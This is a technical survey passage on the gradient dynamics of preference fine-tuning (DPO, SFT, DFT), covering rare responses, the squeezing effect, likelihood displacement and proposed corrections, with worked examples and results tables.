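The norm of a response's total gradient also depends on whether its token gradients point the same way. Suppose a response has one token with probability one in a million and 499 tokens with probability 0.99. The rare token's gradient has a norm of at least 1, and each of the others has a norm of about 0.01. If those 499 gradients are orthogonal, their sum has a norm of about 0.22 and the rare token dominates. If they point in the same direction, their sum has a norm of about 5 and the common tokens dominate.

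The gradient with respect to the parameters is found by multiplying the gradient with respect to the logits by the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each parameter affects each logit. Li's analysis leaves this matrix out because it depends on the architecture. Yang and colleagues include the network's layers by assuming that each one can stretch or shrink a gradient only within fixed limits. The size of the gradient at any layer then lies between two multiples of 1 − p, but these multiples can be far apart. If every layer multiplied the gradient by between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper limit after 28 layers would be about 275 times the lower one. The argument therefore rules out growth in proportion to 1/p, but how closely real gradients follow 1 − p has to be measured.

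Because responses share parameters, training on one can also change the probability of another. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probabilities of most other responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, an instance of likelihood displacement.

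### Analyses that find a dominant rejected response

Several papers conclude that DPO has a gradient problem with rare responses, especially rejected ones. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, write ∇log π as ∇π/π and infer that updates are larger for low-probability responses, as Wu and colleagues did for SFT. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, differentiate the loss with respect to π(y⁻), which gives β times the sigmoid coefficient divided by π(y⁻). (This is Jay Hyeon Cho, not the Kyunghyun Cho of the blog post.) They warn of "unbounded updates" as π(y⁻) approaches zero. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from a similar analysis that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones, and leaves experiments to future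 work.

The derivatives in these papers are correct, but they are taken with respect to a response's probability, which an optimizer can't adjust directly. The optimizer adjusts parameters, which change the logits, and a given change in the logit of a rare response changes its probability very little.

The following table shows the effect of one DPO step on the pair in which B (probability 0.09) is chosen and C (probability 0.01) is rejected, with β = 0.1 and a step size of 1 on the logits.

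| Quantity | B (chosen) | C (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss with respect to the probability | −0.56 | 5.0 |
| Change in logit | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.046 | −0.054 |
| Change in probability | +0.0042 | −0.0005 |

The rejected response dominates by a factor of nine on the first measure. The changes in the logits are equal, and the changes in log-probability are nearly equal. B gains about eight times as much probability as C loses, and most of the gain comes from A. This follows from Ma and colleagues' own theorem, in which the change in a response's probability is proportional to the probability itself. The table omits the change in parameters because it depends on the network, but B and C contribute about equally to it if their Jacobians are similar.

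*3D-Properties* (2024) finds that the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability becomes extremely large, but after extending the calculation to the logits of single tokens, it concludes that DPO may not cause numerical instability there. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities and unbalanced only in probabilities. In their example, the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the derivative for the rejected response is five times as large. With the step used in the table, however, the chosen response would gain about four times as much probability as the rejected one would lose.

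When the chosen response is already very likely, training lowers the log-probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the chosen one. In a single softmax, the log-probability of the chosen response rises in proportion to 1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻), and that of the rejected response falls in proportion to 1 + π(y⁺) − π(y⁻). If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02, the fall is about 16 times the rise, since a probability of 0.9 has little room to grow. For responses of several hundred tokens, both probabilities are close to zero, so both expressions are close to 1. A similar asymmetry can still appear at individual tokens, because the gradients of chosen tokens shrink as training makes those tokens likely, while the gradients of rejected tokens grow towards their limit.

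#### Do the proposed corrections help?

The corrections from these analyses are much milder than the imbalance they are meant to fix. To equalize the derivatives exactly, AdaDPO would have to multiply the chosen response's coefficient by π(y⁺)/π(y⁻), which can be extremely large or small for long responses. Chen and colleagues instead tested a version that uses a per-token ratio, measured relative to the reference model and capped at 2. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 16 combinations of learning rate and β. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, AdaDPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than DPO in 13 of the 16 combinations, and its best result was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has more technical questions, DPO scored slightly higher than AdaDPO (42.9% against 41.5%), but the confidence intervals overlapped.

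Ma and colleagues' Balanced-DPO multiplies β by a factor λ for the chosen response and by 1 − λ for the rejected one, where λ is log π(y⁻) divided by the sum of the two log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities are −300 for the chosen response and −350 for the rejected one, λ is 0.54. The chosen response's coefficient is then less than a fifth larger than the rejected one's, although the chosen response is e⁵⁰ times as probable. Both coefficients are also roughly halved. Balanced-DPO lowered the harm score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from −1.94 to −4.13 (lower is better), but this comparison does not separate the effect of unequal weighting from that of smaller coefficients. A simpler variant, which only increases the chosen response's gradient by up to 30%, reached −2.55. Giving chosen responses somewhat more weight may therefore help, but these results are not evidence that 1/π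 describes the size of DPO's updates.

Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, replaces π(y⁻) in the loss with a mixture of the policy and the reference model. An equal mixture multiplies the gradient through log π(y⁻) by π(y⁻)/[π(y⁻) + π_ref(y⁻)]. That factor is one half at the start and about 0.01 once the rejected response has fallen to 1% of its original probability, so the method effectively stops pushing down responses that have already become rare. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing them down, and only the sigmoid coefficient reduces the rate. Bounded-DPO therefore changes training even though DPO's updates were never unbounded.

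### Measured gradients in reinforcement learning

The most direct measurements come from reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues studied GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the tokens of answers that score above the group's average. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles and sorted the tokens into four groups by their probability p. The gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p, as their theory predicts for the gradient with respect to the logits.

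Yang and colleagues then applied updates from one group of tokens at a time. Updating only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of all tokens in much the same pattern as the full update. It even changed the tokens with a probability above 0.75 more than updating those tokens directly did. In the full update, slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens that should have become more likely did. The gradients of low-probability tokens thus largely determined how the high-probability tokens changed. But GRPO performed much worse when the high-probability tokens were left out of training.

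*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The norm of the gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was 409% of the full gradient's norm, compared with 50% for tokens with a probability above 0.8. The figure can exceed 100% because gradients from different tokens can partly cancel.

In the same paper, the pattern reversed when training made many updates on one batch of samples. GRPO ignores a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved too far in the intended direction from its value at sampling time. Low-probability tokens cross this limit more often because their probability ratios vary more. They dominated the gradient with 2 updates per batch, but as the number of updates grew, the limit removed most of their contribution and high-probability tokens dominated instead. Without the limit, the gradient norm rose to about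 200 times its usual value. Plain DPO has no such ratio or limit, so this reversal does not apply to it.

The models in both studies trained on their own samples, so low-probability tokens appeared only about as often as the policy produced them, yet these tokens still dominated the gradient. Off-policy data usually contain more of them, which should strengthen the effect in supervised fine-tuning. This prediction is less certain for DPO, because the gradients from chosen and rejected responses can cancel. The evidence for DPO consists mostly of derivations and benchmark scores rather than measurements of how gradients vary with response probability.

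### Length, β, clipping and the optimizer

DPO sums the gradients of a response's tokens, so doubling the number of tokens can double the response's gradient if the token gradients point the same way. Length affects the response's probability far more. If every token has probability one half, a 400-token response is about 10⁶⁰ times less likely than a 200-token one. If 1/π were used to estimate each response's influence on the gradient, the longer response would appear to dominate by that factor, even though it contributes only twice as many tokens. Chen and colleagues found that AdaDPO without length normalization was less stable on long responses.

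The constant β affects each pair's share of the gradient only through the sigmoid, because outside it β multiplies every pair's gradient equally. If the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities has grown by 10 since the start of training, the sigmoid coefficient is 0.27 with β = 0.1 and 0.48 with β = 0.01. A small β therefore keeps the pairs' shares similar for longer, but it also keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses long after they have become rare.

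Gradient clipping usually shrinks the gradient of a whole batch when its norm exceeds a threshold. Every example's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so a rare response keeps its share of the batch's gradient. Clipping does limit how far a batch with many unlikely tokens can move the model compared with other batches.

**Adaptive optimizers.** Adam and its variants divide each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient sizes. This largely removes the effect of multiplying all gradients by a constant such as β. It does not equalize the contributions of different examples, because the optimizer rescales their summed gradient rather than each example's gradient. Yang and colleagues trained with the variant AdamW but measured the changes in probability with plain gradient descent, so their results do not show whether an adaptive optimizer weakens or strengthens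 the dominance of rare tokens.

### Conditions for domination

In supervised fine-tuning, responses that the policy rarely generates dominate the gradient when they make up a substantial part of the data and the policy already predicts most of the remaining tokens with near certainty. They contribute little if they are also rare in the data, however large the weight 1/π is.

In DPO, rare responses need more than low probability to dominate the gradient. They dominate if their pairs still have large sigmoid coefficients after the other pairs have been learned, or if the responses are much longer or contain many more unlikely tokens. If many off-policy responses share a style that the policy seldom uses, their gradients can also add up, while the gradients of more varied responses partly cancel.

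A single pair can rarely dominate the way one draw did in Owen's simulation, where that draw carried 43% of the total weight. Suppose a batch has 128 pairs of similar length and difficulty. At the start of training, each contributes 0.8% of the total. If one pair later reaches the maximum coefficient of 1 while the others have fallen to 0.12, its share is still only about 6%. For its share to reach 43%, the coefficients of the other 127 pairs would have to average about 0.01, which would mean the model had learned almost all of them.

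## What happens when the rare response is the rejected one?

A single DPO step cannot lower a rejected response's probability by much, however rare the response is. But training takes many steps, and the same rejected responses recur when the dataset is fixed.

With on-policy sampling, training pushes a rejected response down less as its probability π(y) falls, because the policy generates it less often. If the log-probability of response C from the earlier example falls by 5, its frequency drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 15,000. Its average contribution to the update is proportional to π(y)∇log π(y), which goes to zero with π(y). In a fixed dataset, C appears every epoch whatever its probability, and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits stays close to its maximum size, so only the sigmoid coefficient in the DPO gradient reduces its effect on the update.

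### How long does DPO keep pushing?

The coefficient is σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the amount by which the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities has grown since the start of training. The coefficient starts at 0.5, and the table gives the values of Δ at which it falls to three lower levels.

| β | Coefficient 0.27 | Coefficient 0.12 | Coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
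| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 | 460 |

At β = 0.01, a pair's coefficient doesn't fall from 0.5 to 0.27 until its gap reaches 100. If the whole gap came from the rejected response, that response would be about 10⁴³ times less likely than at the start. In a 200-token response, the average token would have lost about 40% of its probability. Long responses therefore reach this gap after a smaller change per token than short ones.

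The practical effect of a small β depends on the optimizer. In the single-softmax model, plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes about 136 steps on one pair to reach a gap of 10 at β = 0.1. It takes about 13,600 steps to reach a gap of 100 at β = 0.01, because β also multiplies every step. Adam largely cancels that multiplier, so a run of fixed length can lower the probability of rejected responses much further at a small β before the coefficient shrinks.

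Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a study of models that take images as well as text, that the sigmoid leaves a "vulnerable region" where the rejected response is already unlikely but the pair's coefficient is still between 0.2 and 0.01. At β = 0.1, the region covers gaps from 14 to 46. They add that a high β makes the problem worse. A high β does enlarge the gradient, but it also shortens the region, which runs from about 3 to 9 at β = 0.5.

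The coefficient depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. A gap of 10 gives the same coefficient whether the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected one's has fallen by 5, or the chosen one's has fallen by 10 and the rejected one's by 20.

### The squeezing effect

The second of those outcomes is common in practice. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where the lost probability goes using a property of the softmax that it calls the squeezing effect.

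Suppose one gradient step pushes down a single option y in a softmax. The gradient of log p_y with respect to the logits is e_y − p, so a downward step of size s changes the logits as follows:

- the logit of y falls by s(1 − p_y)
- the logit of every other option i rises by s × p_i

So options that were already likely get a larger boost. The table shows the result for the three responses used earlier, with s = 1.

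| Option | Before | After pushing down C | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.956 | 0.882 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down C lowers C's probability by less than 0.01. A gains 0.056, mostly from B, which loses nearly six times as much as C although the step did not target it. If the step had lowered only C's logit by the same amount, B would have gained slightly. Pushing down A, the response that on-policy sampling would usually supply, instead spreads probability over B and C.

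Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a softmax on top of fixed features, the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains it. They describe the rest of the squeezing effect as trends. More of the remaining options lose probability when the distribution is more concentrated, and the squeezing gets stronger as the rejected option gets rarer. With a uniform distribution there is no squeezing, and all other options gain equally.

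When the policy is already nearly certain, squeezing can change log-probabilities a lot while barely changing probabilities. If A has probability 0.999, B 0.0009 and C 0.0001, the same push on C cuts B to about 37% of its former value, while A gains less than 0.001. Most of the experiments below measure log-probabilities, which can fall sharply without much change in what the model usually generates.

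#### Does squeezing occur in DPO?

The proof covers only the negative gradient, but DPO always pairs it with a positive one. In a single softmax, the two normalizers cancel, so A's logit does not change when B is chosen and C is rejected. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ, as they do once the two responses have diverged. From that point on, the rejected response's tokens receive only the negative gradient, and how far the effect spreads to other text depends on the parameters the contexts share.

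To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, chosen responses, rejected responses and rephrasings of both all eventually became less likely. The exception was whichever token the model ranked first at each position of the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning (from −130 to −90).

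Each of these top-ranked tokens is conditioned on the chosen text before it, so together they may not form a good answer, or even a single answer. The measurement shows that the policy became more confident in its own first guesses. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference tuning. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO makes the policy more concentrated, and it made the later decline faster, as the theory predicts.

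They then tried making the rejected responses less rare. Before DPO, they fine-tuned one model on both the chosen and rejected responses, and another on only the chosen ones. The first model was slightly worse at that point, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge, and its confidence in its top-ranked tokens rose more slowly. This supports the idea that rarity matters, although the extra fine-tuning may have helped in other ways.

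### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing is one proposed cause of likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

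Displacement does not require long responses or large datasets. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models to give the preferred one-word answer to prompts asking whether they agree with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of the chosen word | Notable gains |
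|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and variants of "sure" |

The displacement in the first row is very large but harmless, because another spelling of "yes" means the same thing. In the other two rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

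#### Similarity as an alternative cause

Both words in each pair follow the same prompt, so the normalizers cancel and squeezing can't explain these results. Razin and colleagues attribute them to the geometry of the model's output layer. A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the context, and the token's output vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose output vector points in that direction.

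Suppose that output vectors have two coordinates and that the first measures how negative a word is.

| Word | Output vector | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0.5) | −0.75 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 0) | −2 |
| Yes | (−2, 0.5) | +2.25 |

The hidden vector moves by (1, 0.5) − (2, 0) = (−1, 0.5), and each logit changes by the inner product of the word's vector with this movement. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1.25, as DPO requires. But "No" differs from "Never" in this example mainly by being less negative, and "Yes" is less negative still. Training also updates the output vectors, which raises "No" and partly offsets its fall.

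Little of the chosen word's own direction remains after the subtraction because the two vectors are similar. The calculation does not involve the probability of the rejected word.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score they call CHES, the centered hidden embedding similarity. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions of the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

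CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by displacement. Training on pairs with low scores even made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, an earlier measure of similarity, had no such relationship with displacement.

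The score also depends on length. If all the hidden vectors were the same unit vector, a pair with 100 chosen and 150 rejected tokens would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000, and swapping the two lengths would give −7,500. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. Since a longer rejected response also adds more negative token gradients, the ranking experiment does not separate the effect of similarity from that of the total downward push. The safety experiment used a length-normalized version of the score, which reduces this problem.

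#### Probability that moves away from refusals

In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above other responses, and a reward model ranked pairs with the same label. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

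The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of prompts. DPO then pushed the probability of one refusal down and that of a similar one up, as with "No" and "Never", and probability moved to compliant responses.

The rejected responses were not rare at the start, because the model had just generated them. They may have become rare as the policy changed and the dataset stayed fixed, so squeezing could still have contributed. But rarity is unlikely to have been the main cause, because off-policy pairs in the same study did not do the harm that these on-policy pairs did. When Razin and colleagues trained on responses that various other models had written and people had labeled, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals did not decline.

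Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest normalized scores also prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses did too, but raised refusals less. Keeping more than 15% of the pairs made refusal rates fall again.

Filtering discards most of the data. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead try small random changes to the model's parameters. They check whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, then combine the results into an update. This way they get some information from pairs of similar responses without applying the DPO loss to them.

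#### What the loss permits

Similarity and squeezing both explain how training moves probability, but the loss itself also does not rule out displacement. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show that the DPO loss can be derived from a weaker version of the usual problem, one that penalizes leaving the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If, for each prompt, some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, every optimal policy for this weaker problem gives both trained responses at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their reference probability. This condition is easy to meet when each prompt has only two labeled responses.

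The penalty term t log t, where t is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, is smallest at t = 1/e. Pipano and colleagues replace it with ½(log t)², which is smallest at t = 1, so lowering the probability below the reference model's no longer reduces the penalty. They analyze which solutions the loss allows but do not predict which one a training run will reach.

### Experiments that vary the rejected response

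If rarity does harm, replacing off-policy rejected responses with on-policy ones should help. *3D-Properties* tests this first in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. Responses that start with a probability of 0.12 represent on-policy data, and those that start at 0.02 represent off-policy data. During DPO, the chosen responses first become more likely and later decline, while two responses that appear in no training pair gain probability. The decline is mildest when both responses in each pair start at 0.12.

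The same study then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. For on-policy data, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For off-policy data, the chosen response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
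|---|---|---|---|
| no DPO | no DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| on-policy | on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| off-policy | on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| on-policy | off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| off-policy | off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

In the smaller model, an off-policy rejected response lowered the score by 6 to 9 points and left the model worse than before DPO, while an off-policy chosen response lowered it by 2 to 4 points. In the larger model, an off-policy rejected response lowered the score by 3 points when the chosen response was on-policy, but raised it by 2 points when the chosen response was also off-policy. Both models scored highest when both responses were on-policy. Rarity is only one possible reason for these differences, because Qwen's solutions also differ in style and in the kinds of mistakes they contain.

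#### Gating the rejected gradient

A more direct test leaves the data alone and weakens the push on a rejected response only once it has become unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

g = σ(α(s − τ))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, α is 50 and τ is 0.10. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, one half when s is 0.1, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.005, so that a few very unlikely tokens can trigger it. That version is much gentler and never reduces the rejected term by more than 56%.

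The other methods limit the push on rejected responses without accounting for how rare each response currently is. DPO-Shift scales down all rejected terms by a common factor, IPO aims for a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. The following changes in log-probability are for Pythia-410M after training on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences. "Extended fine-tuning" is Ren and Sutherland's remedy.

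| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO (geometric mean) | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO (10th percentile) | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gating stopped the fall in the probability of chosen responses and nearly stopped it for unrelated ones. But Cal-DPO, which does not take rarity into account, did almost as well, and IPO removed most of the fall for chosen responses. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how far training separates the two responses in each pair. Gating also keeps the sigmoid coefficient high for longer, which pushes the chosen response up more strongly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pushing the rejected response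 down less.

Extended fine-tuning did not protect the chosen responses here, although Ren and Sutherland reported that it improved win rates. It did reduce the damage to unrelated responses by about a quarter.

The problem also varied greatly between models. With plain DPO on the same dataset, chosen responses fell by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Rejected responses fell by just 0.9 in LLaMA-7B, so DPO had barely separated the pairs, which left little opportunity for squeezing. With gating, chosen responses rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

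Evidence that gating produces better answers is limited. Mouiche and Bahi report win rates of 52.0% to 68.7% for gated methods over their ungated versions, but on only 30 prompts. With 30 independent comparisons, chance alone gives the win rate a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same gate, based on the average log-probability of the rejected response's tokens, in Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Their method scored 89.6 on MMBench, a test of image understanding, compared with 84.9 for plain DPO. The gate alone does not explain this difference, because the method also changed the supervised stage and used mainly on-policy rejected responses.

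### What negative gradients contribute

Pushing responses down can do harm, but dropping the negative gradient altogether would slow preference learning. In a single softmax, a full DPO step widens the gap between the two logits by 2 units (before multiplying by β and the coefficient). A step on the chosen response alone widens it by 1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻). If B is chosen and C rejected, that is 0.92, a little under half of the full step. If A is chosen and C rejected, it is 0.11, about one-eighteenth of the full step. The negative gradient therefore contributes most to separating a pair when the policy already favors the chosen response.

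However, faster separation may not improve answers or shorten training. Zhang and colleagues report that their method, which weakens the push on unlikely rejected responses, converged in fewer steps than plain DPO. In *3D-Properties*, using a smaller β for rejected responses than for chosen ones improved results on mathematics. But on a poem-writing task with the chosen β at 0.1, lowering the rejected β below 0.08 no longer improved performance consistently.

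Wang, Wang and colleagues studied what the rejected part of the DPO loss does over a whole training run in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026). They took responses from the fully trained model and computed the gradient of the loss on them at earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they then computed the inner product between this gradient and the gradient of either the chosen or the rejected part of the DPO loss. A positive value means that this part was moving the model towards its final responses.

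On new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the chosen part accounted for most of the movement toward the endpoints, and the rejected part had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen part moved the model toward the endpoints early in training, while the rejected part moved it away. These roles reversed later in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative gradients may therefore help DPO generalize beyond its training prompts. The endpoints are the responses the model produced at the end of training, so a positive score does not show that an update improved the answers.

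Wang and colleagues' ablation measures quality more directly. In one run they removed the rejected part early in training, when its score was negative, and in another they removed the chosen part late in training. Both changes lowered the win rate, so the early negative gradients were useful even while they pointed away from the model's eventual answers. They interpret this effect as a form of regularization that restrains the chosen part.

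They also tested a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the chosen part to the rejected part. It had higher win rates than standard DPO on AlpacaEval for all the models they tried, the largest of which had eight billion parameters. This schedule gives the rejected part the most weight late in training, when DPO has usually made the rejected responses rarest, whereas gating reduces that part's influence at that point. Both findings can hold if much of the displacement in ordinary instruction tuning is benign, because the evidence for gating is mostly log-probabilities rather than the win rates used to support the schedule. Razin and colleagues think much of it probably is benign, since DPO often works well there, but their refusal experiment shows that this assumption is unsafe when training a model to refuse.

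## What happens when the rare response is the preferred one?

When the rare response is the chosen one, training raises its probability, which can correct the model or make it memorize noise. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a 2% chance when naming the capital of Australia, and gives "Observe" a 2% chance as the first word of a proof it would normally begin with "We". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes both tokens up equally hard, but only the first update corrects an error, while the second copies one writer's habit. Li, He and colleagues likewise distinguish two kinds of unlikely tokens in demonstrations.

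A correct response can be rare even for the expert who wrote it, because many prompts have many good answers. *InfoSFT* (2026) warns that pushing the probability of every observed response towards one risks fitting individual samples instead of the expert's distribution.

Most of the evidence on this dilemma comes from SFT on demonstrations, where every response counts as preferred, and much less comes from preference pairs.

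### Dynamic fine-tuning on mathematics

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) weights each token's loss by the token's current probability. In effect, it maximizes the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens instead of their log-probabilities.

Wu and colleagues trained five models for one epoch on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public mathematics dataset. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per question.

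| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

On most of the benchmarks, DFT passed SFT's best final accuracy within 10 to 20 steps, or at most about 5,000 examples. That is very little data for learning new mathematics, so DFT was probably drawing out abilities the models already had.

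Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT works because demonstrations that are hard to fit are more likely to be noise. But the tokens that DFT left with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which looks more like a difference in style than mistakes. DFT's lead over SFT was smaller with cleaner data. On solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and filtered for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 29.2 with SFT and 38.2 with DFT, although training also lasted three epochs instead of one.

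The inverse weight from the SFT derivation applies to whole responses, so cancelling it exactly requires multiplying each response's loss by that response's probability. Wu and colleagues tried this, and the model scored 15.8, no better than before training. Long responses have such small probabilities that this weighting nearly eliminates their gradients. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead gave 17.2, slightly less than SFT. DFT's success therefore depends on which tokens it emphasizes within a response, and is not evidence that rare responses as a whole should get less weight.

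#### The comparison with DPO

Wu and colleagues also compared DFT with DPO. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated four solutions to each of 100,000 questions, and an automatic checker identified about 140,000 correct ones. DFT and SFT trained on the correct solutions, while DPO trained on 100,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. DFT scored 35.4, SFT 24.0 and DPO 23.2. GRPO, which kept generating new solutions during training, reached 32.0.

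The model generated these solutions itself, so the data were on-policy when training began. At the first update, all correct solutions to a given question had the same implicit weight, so there was no excess weight on rare ones for DFT to remove. DFT still beat SFT by 11 points on the same data.

Sharpening is a likely reason. *PriFT* (2026) tracked token probabilities during training and found that DFT quickly pushed many initially likely tokens close to one, while many unlikely tokens stayed near zero. Wu and colleagues sampled their test answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model with more spread-out probabilities makes more random errors than a sharper one. Part of DFT's lead may therefore come from fewer random errors rather than better reasoning. The experiment is also limited as a ranking of DFT and DPO because it covers only one model and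 one set of DPO hyperparameters.

### Why multiplying by π slows learning

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, place SFT and DFT in one family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. As α approaches 0 the loss becomes −log p, the SFT loss, and at α = 1 it has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient with respect to the demonstrated token's logit has size

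p^α × (1 − p)

For SFT, the gradient on the target token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For DFT, it is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A token with a probability near zero therefore gets almost no gradient, just like one the model has already learned.

The effect on learning time is severe. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and training repeats the same example with a step size of 0.1 on the logits. The table gives the approximate number of steps until the demonstrated token reaches a probability of one half.

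| Starting probability | SFT gradient | DFT gradient | Steps with SFT | Steps with DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 15 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 28 | 540 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 51 | 50,000 |

When the starting probability p is small, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/p under SFT but in proportion to 1/p under DFT. In a real model the delay can be shorter because related examples may also raise the token's probability, though an isolated fact gets little of this help.

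Wu and colleagues found this weakness in their own method. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on synthetic tasks. DFT had a smaller gap between training and test performance there, but it could not fit highly complex data well.

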